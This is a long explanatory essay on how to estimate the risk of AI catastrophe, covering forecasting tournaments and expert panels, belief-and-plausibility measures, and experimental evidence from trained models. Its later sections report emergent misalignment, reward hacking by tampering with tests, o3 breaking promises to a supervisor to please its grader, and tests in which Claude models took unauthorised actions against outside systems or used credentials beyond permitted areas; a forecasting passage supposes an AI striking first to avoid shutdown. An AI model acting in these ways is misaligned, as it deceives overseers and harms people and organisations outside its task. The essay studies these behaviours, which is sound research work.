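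Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a guess is a poor reason to stop a company from releasing an AI model openly. They want policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

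In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that this advice already contains estimates. Calling a risk negligible assigns it a low probability, and anyone who says restrictions would increase it can be asked by how much. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, thinks numbers make such beliefs easier to compare and to revise after new events. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers similarly argues that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

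Decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. A researcher commenting on the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggests first working out how high a risk would have to be to change a particular decision. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worthwhile if the risk exceeds

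10 billion / (0.1 × 100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that rejects the safety rule on these grounds is acting as if the risk were lower than 0.1%. It only needs to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure. But the rule of succession gives forecasts of 23% and 4.5%, which would justify the safety rule, and 0.025%, which would not. So governments cannot avoid judging the risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that putting a number on the judgement does not make it better founded.

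### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes measuring the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) His example is a six-sided die with three sides hidden, one visible side marked with a star, and two visible sides blank.

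| Measure | What it counts | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Sides that certainly have a star | 1/6 ≈ 17% |
| Plausibility | Sides that could have a star | 4/6 ≈ 67% |
| Probability | Share of visible sides with a star | 1/3 ≈ 33% |

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, is ignorance. The probability of 1/3 requires a further assumption, that the hidden sides have stars as often as the visible ones. If each hidden side instead has an even chance of a star, the probability is

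1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12 ≈ 42%

Belief and plausibility stay the same under either assumption.

Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He converts them to a probability with the formula *C* / (*C* + *N*). Two groups in one study gave probabilities of extinction from AI that were 250 times apart, at 0.1% and 25%. Lohn shows that they could still have had the same belief:

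| Group | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the groups agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it. Nobody asked the forecasters for these numbers, so their real disagreement may have been different. Lohn recommends that policymakers ask experts how likely the outcome is and how strong the evidence is on each side.

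The approach suits evidence of doubtful relevance. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports an 80% belief in his guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right. Human evolution can be treated the same way. Someone who thinks evolution has a 20% chance of being a reliable guide to AI could hold a 20% belief that AI will end up with the wrong goals, and count the other 80% as ignorance.

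Combining several experts is more difficult. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%

If the rest of their belief is that no catastrophe will happen, their combined belief in a catastrophe is only 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst treats the conflict between them. Lohn acknowledges that the available methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts would still be trying to quantify something unknowable.

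With no evidence on either side, belief is zero, plausibility is 100%, and the formula for probability divides zero by zero. Belief and plausibility describe ignorance more accurately than the rule of succession does, but they make decisions harder. For both groups in Lohn's example, belief is below the 0.1% at which the safety rule becomes worthwhile and plausibility is far above it, so a government would still have to decide how cautious to be about what nobody knows.

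## How have forecasters handled the disagreement, and how accurate were they?

Researchers can't determine the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, but they can check whether skilled forecasters agree about it and whether their shorter-term forecasts come true. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has done this since 2022. Worried and unworried participants in its studies have debated for months without changing their views much, and their accuracy so far doesn't show who is right about the long run.

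### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of its 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts in AI or other fields relevant to threats to humanity. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing and revised them in teams. FRI could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts, and it could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. So for questions about the years after 2030, it rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

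Hadshar, writing with FRI, gives the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" here means AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, and "catastrophe" means it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
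| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' median extinction forecast for 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their forecast for 2100 is only about eight times as high. The expert medians come from about 30 people, since most of the experts worked on other threats.

The discussion did little to bring the groups together. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and even though they could earn money for persuading others. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) think participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, since the result would be puzzling if they had been methodically weighing evidence. They think participants did this more freely on questions too distant for anyone to prove them wrong.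 They found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried the others were.

That may be part of the explanation, but careful people who start from different assumptions will also keep disagreeing if their discussion brings no new observations. In four months of exchanging comments, no one could observe how a very advanced AI behaves. The format didn't help either. Participants who commented on the announcement remember slow written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates. One of them often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

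The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on AI risk. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

The reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics, because the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts who did this best, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

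Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, leaving the experts' figure six times as high. The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.

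Several of the sceptical arguments teams wrote down were about whether AI could kill everyone. One was that some people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to hunt them down. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it might attack first to avoid being shut down. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, both groups still gave AI the largest share.

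### Agreement where there was a record

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that both groups forecast sensibly wherever they had clear past data. By his estimate, centuries of records suggest about a 20% chance of a catastrophic natural pandemic by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which he considers reasonable given modern medicine. The groups also nearly agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, which he lists as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

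The pattern is real but has exceptions. According to FRI, the groups were closest on the risk of nuclear war, although no nuclear war has ever killed a tenth of humanity. Past data also improved the groups' agreement more than their accuracy, since both proved too optimistic about green technology.

Without a record of the event, participants had to choose a reference class. Alexander quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most. McCluskey says many of his fellow superforecasters saw the latest progress in AI as another round of the hype that had led to disappointment before. They also remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted. This was a proper outside view, based on several cases. But whether the AI of 2022 belonged with the earlier disappointments depended on technical details,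 and McCluskey could not get the others to look at them closely.

Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He wondered whether to defer to so many well-qualified people. He calls deferring in this way taking the outside view, which is one of the looser uses of the term that Kokotajlo objected to. McCluskey's account of the arguments made him less willing to defer, and he settled on 20% to 25%.

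### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). It recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the wider effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants.

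The groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

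Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of movement. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked whether the groups expected different things in the near future. They had participants look for cruxes, here questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of further progress produced no such finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer would narrow the gap within a typical pair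 of one sceptic and one concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a result that looks this poor. Rosenberg and colleagues give two examples of a fairly informative question. A concerned participant starts with a forecast of 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance. The forecast falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. A sceptic starts at 1% and also gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic's forecast rises to 3.37% if that event happens and falls to 0.41% if it doesn't.

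Suppose that one event had both effects. If it happened, the two people would be only 2.8 points apart. If it didn't, they would be 29.3 points apart. On average, the gap would be

0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 = 24

points, which is exactly where it started. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is already the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. So if two people agree on how likely the answers are, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer together, unless it might make them swap sides. The Forecasting Research Institute makes the same point more briefly: if a question that would greatly reduce the disagreement existed, the two groups would already disagree less. The 5% therefore suggests that they had fairly similar expectations for the years up to 2030, and it is not a sign of stubbornness.

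### Slow change or displaced species

The groups agreed more about the long run than their headline forecasts suggest. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned gave 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned gave 40%. But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

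Several sceptics found their own forecasts alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement about this century to four questions:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction
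- whether killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Human evolution is evidence only about how often AI systems will develop such goals.

The groups also had different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned started from the example of large mammals that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The sceptics also doubted that arguments with many theoretical steps help much with forecasting, while the concerned gave them more weight.

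It would be too simple to say that the sceptics took the outside view and the concerned took the inside view. Both groups began with past cases. "The world usually changes slowly" summarises a great many ordinary years, and it leaves out the farming and industrial revolutions unless someone decides to count them. The real difference in method was over theory, and here the sceptics had a point. If an argument has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is

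0.8^5 ≈ 33%

This lowers confidence in the argument, but not to anywhere near 0.12%. A catastrophe could also happen in ways the argument doesn't describe.

Social influence may matter too. In both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence. That is sensible, but it can also stop a whole group from changing its views while each member waits for the others.

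*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that a more public debate also involved a disagreement about causes. It uses several language models to break down what people said about AI risk in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and sorts their premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The speakers differed little in their moral values. On existential risk, they differed mainly over "design vs. emergence", which is roughly whether complex systems do what their designers intended or develop behaviour that nobody designed. Yudkowsky and his critics have much the same disagreement over whether training produces the goals that developers want.

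On jobs, the speakers disagreed about whether theories based on past technologies apply to AI, which is close to a dispute about reference classes. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample, but the finding about existential risk fits Rosenberg and colleagues' result that the groups disagreed about how often AI will develop dangerous goals.

### How accurate the short-range forecasts were

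By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares these with the forecasts. Both groups had expected too little from AI. The table shows how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
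| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had given each result roughly two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by

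2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

to 1. But improvements in language models contributed to all of them, so together they are worth much less than that, and perhaps not much more than one result.

Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts made the larger errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate only on AI.

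Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change method and no evidence that they beat extending the trend. The simple methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

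This gives some support to the sceptics' habits of assuming slow change and distrusting clever arguments, which work well for forecasting most things a few years ahead. Extending a trend isn't strictly an outside view, but it doesn't need a causal theory either. On AI, however, assuming slow change led the superforecasters to treat what happened as very unlikely. None of the questions FRI describes tested Yudkowsky's causal argument about the goals that training produces; a benchmark score measures how capable a system is, whatever its goals are.

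FRI had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and people's long-range forecasts. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate, so a good record on short-range questions like these is not yet a reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3%.

Survival will not settle the matter either, as Alexander points out. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 2100, that outcome will have had a 99.62% chance according to the superforecasters and a 97% chance according to the experts:

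99.62 / 97 ≈ 1.03

The superforecasters would gain almost nothing from being right. Questions about 2030 should be more informative, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%.

### A bet on the Olympiad

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement that would soon be settled, and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and according to a reader's comment under the post, Christiano confirmed the outcome.

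Christiano had worked out beforehand how much credit each side should get. An AI gold was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on his own:

16% / 8% = 2

The absence of one would have favoured Christiano by only

92% / 84% ≈ 1.1

So someone who had trusted the two men equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano later stopped recommending this, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate of those recorded here, ahead of the AI experts' 8.6% and the superforecasters' 2.3%, although the exact conditions differed. But he too had thought an AI would probably not win gold.

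Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet could not test whether progress follows trends, because AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend. It also had little to do with "deep facts about intelligence".

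His later comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the prediction site Manifold, make the test look even narrower. At first he thought a gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. Within a week, without any news about AI, he raised his estimate after looking at old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He thinks that people tend to overestimate how hard tasks in their own field are for machines, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the subject on which they differed most. But he adds that progress in AI mathematics had been near the top of the range he expected.

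The bet had no bearing on whether training gives an AI the goals its developers intend. Yudkowsky had first suggested predictions closer to the main dispute, such as whether the world economy will double within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on such growth, but he noted that Yudkowsky, if he won, could hardly collect the money until just before the world ended.

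### Forecasts in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes FRI's current project, a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts about AI every month. One of the paper's authors is Arvind Narayanan. He and Kapoor had argued that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI, but most of the panel's questions are about nearer events, against which forecasts can be checked. FRI also puts questions to superforecasters and the public.

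Both experts and superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI. For FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists rated how important AI will be by 2040, as they had in 2025, on a ten-point scale of technologies with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

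In the same survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts expected it around 2050 and the superforecasters around 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts.

In 2022, the superforecasters had been the group that expected slower progress. These are not necessarily the same people, but the change suggests that forecasters who start by assuming slow change can revise that assumption when trends speed up. Such revisions may still not be enough. In the spring of 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest task that AI could do with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had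 already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Faster timelines need not bring much more fear of extinction, since the superforecasters of 2022 put it at only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070. For FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe in two imagined futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were:

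| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

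### Different catastrophes and different wording

These forecasts don't all refer to the same event. The panel and the tournament both defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The panel's 10% for rapid progress is therefore best compared with the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, not with their 3% for extinction or the collaboration's 20% for an existential catastrophe. But the 2026 forecast assumes rapid progress and comes from different experts, so the drop from 12% to 10% is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

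Other researchers define catastrophe much more loosely. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) covers a study in which two research groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe.

| Study | What counts as the event | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
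| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| 2023 collaboration | AI causes extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
| 2026 panel | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| 2026 MIT study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, within five years | Experts: above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk |

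The concerned participants of 2023 gave a 20% probability to a far more extreme event than the 2026 experts considered, yet the experts gave theirs only 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The choice of forecasters can therefore affect the probability more than the definition of the event does.

The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. FRI once asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, sometimes as a percentage and sometimes as odds, such as 1 in 1,000. A commenter on FRI's tournament announcement points out that the estimates given as odds were about a million times lower, and suspects that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had settled views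 and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter agreed but noted that even a much smaller effect would still change the forecasts a lot. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' forecasts by a factor of a thousand, their 3% chance of extinction would become about 1 in 33,000.

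## Does direct evidence from trained AI systems now outweigh the analogy?

Past cases are most useful when nobody can observe the case in question. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* illustrates this with war. Most wars have fewer than a million casualties, so it is reasonable to start by assuming that the next war probably will too. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million, because almost any evidence from that war is a better guide to its casualties than the average of all wars.

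The essay's author thinks the comparison with evolution may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005. Researchers can now watch how trained models behave in situations unlike their training, and the author considers even poor evidence of this kind much better than the analogy. A commenter on the essay prefers human learning to evolution as an analogy, but also ranks the human learning analogy below experiments on language models.

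The argument is right about existing models, but Yudkowsky's forecast concerns an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and nobody has observed one. Today's models resemble such an AI far more than early humans do, so they are a closer reference class, but experiments on them are still indirect evidence about it.

The author also describes how direct evidence overturned another analogy. In 2015, they expected any AI capable of intelligent behaviour to have easily observed goals, because intelligent animals do. Chatbots later held intelligent conversations while showing little sign of pursuing goals. The example is weaker now, because developers run such models as agents that work through long tasks on their own.

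### Narrow training, broad effects

Researchers can train the same model several times and change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with human evolution. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a broad range of questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

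*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set had the same kind of effect, which was slightly stronger when the advice was subtly wrong than when it was obviously wrong.

To separate the effect of insecure code from that of extra training, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared three versions of each of four large models: the original, a copy trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code. Researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. In all four models, alignment scores fell after training on insecure code.

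The effect is not universal, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it in GPT-4o on all six of its tests, with the largest rise, 23.1 percentage points, in deception. Results were inconsistent across models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the damage as uneven from question to question, but they could partly predict the variation from the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning.

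These experiments support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that there is no simple link between what developers train for and what they get. But they differ from the human case, in which natural selection favoured reproduction and people came to want other things. In the experiments, researchers trained a model to do something bad, and it also behaved badly in situations it hadn't been trained on. Good behaviour can spread as well. OpenAI trained a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and it did better than a comparison model on over 80% of more than 50 tests of alignment and good conduct.

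### Learning to cheat

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers choose the bad examples used in training. Reward hacking is closer to the evolutionary argument because developers don't intend it. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating, for instance by tampering with the tests that check a program instead of fixing the program.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else happens to a model that learns to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that training on open cheating makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the risk that cheating could lead to sabotage of research.

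A later experiment, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), compared training runs in which the model learned to cheat with runs in which it never did. Misalignment rose at about the time cheating began, and did not rise in the runs without cheating. Models trained with prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable also cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

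Nothing in human evolution corresponds to that result. Natural selection acted on our ancestors without any instructions about what a behaviour meant, so the human case gives no reason to expect that a few words in a prompt could change what a system learns from the same rewards. Such prompts give developers a kind of control that was absent from natural selection, but it is imperfect. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

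*Shallow Beliefs* also reports an attempt to instil the same attitude in advance, by training a model on invented documents in which cheating was compatible with good values. The model expressed this belief when questioned, even under hostile prompting, but still became misaligned once it learned to cheat. A model's stated beliefs are therefore a poor guide to how further training will change it.

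### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please the grader will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The example of the red barn made the same point, that many goals fit one training record. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research (an AI safety organisation) and OpenAI, found a way to tell two such goals apart:

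1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that developed its abilities and included no safety training.
2. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained the other copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
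3. They gave both copies a programming task that required a certain tool, and had them promise a supervisor not to use it.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise to finish the task.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

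In terms of odds, the change in the documents made the earlier version about twice as likely to break its promise, and the later version far more so:

(40 / 60) / (24 / 76) ≈ 2

(87 / 13) / (9 / 91) ≈ 68

The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral content, such as using single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users and leadership as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds results for two models that another group had trained to cheat. The gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and much less in the other, which had learned cheating less thoroughly.

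This result calls for caution, partly because OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. The documents also made both copies of the earlier version keep their promises more often than before, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. This could mean that Olmo doesn't care about its grader, or that the documents never changed its beliefs deeply enough to affect its behavior.

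If the o3 result holds, it reverses the human case in one respect. People came to care about things that used to go along with genetic success, such as sweetness and sex. Later versions of o3 focused more on the score itself, which was the criterion that training applied. Training may therefore sometimes come close to making its criterion the system's goal, which Yudkowsky warns developers not to count on in item 16 of his essay. Developers still would not like the outcome, because the score is only a stand-in for what they want. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, that is an outer alignment problem. Yudkowsky could still be right about o3, since the method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

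Why would longer training have this effect? *Physics of RL*, an essay with a simple mathematical model, suggests that variety is responsible. A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there, but working out what the grader wants pays off everywhere. Suppose that each rewarded round of training makes a strategy 1.1 times as common, and that pleasing the grader starts out 1,000 times rarer than any of the tricks. If all 100 rounds use one kind of task, the trick for that task and the habit of pleasing the grader grow equally, and the habit stays 1,000 times rarer. If the rounds are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick earns reward in only ten of them:

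each trick: 1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

pleasing the grader: 1.1^100 / 1,000 ≈ 13.8

The habit ends up about five times as common as any trick. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) turns this style of reasoning into a general framework and tests it on real training runs. The framework describes and measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, much as a biologist might for a gene variant. Work of this kind may eventually do what people have wanted the evolutionary analogy to do, because it applies the logic of selection to AI training and measures the quantities there instead of assuming they match those of early humans.

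### How often models misbehave

Laboratory experiments show what behaviour training can produce, but not how often deployed models behave that way. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some of the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

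Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models got into outsiders' computer systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up left them connected. Anthropic searched for more cases and found none as serious. How rare such behaviour looks depends on which records one counts:

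| Records | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the AISI test | 9 in 43 | 21% |
| Hacking tests in which Anthropic first suspected internet access | 3 in 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Records of many kinds in Anthropic's wider search | 4 in 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The incidents differ in kind and severity, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But they vary so widely mainly because models had more opportunity to cause incidents in some settings than in others. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million records showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, and a model can't break into outside systems it can't reach. The lowest rate fairly describes ordinary use so far. For a future AI with much more access, the AISI rate may be the better guide, although it comes from a single test of the model that behaved worst.

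The newest models do much better on some tests. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used login details or files outside the area they were permitted to use, in a test environment with deliberately weak barriers. The rate fell within a few months from 39% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. Barnett and colleagues would expect this improvement from developers who find and repair faults.

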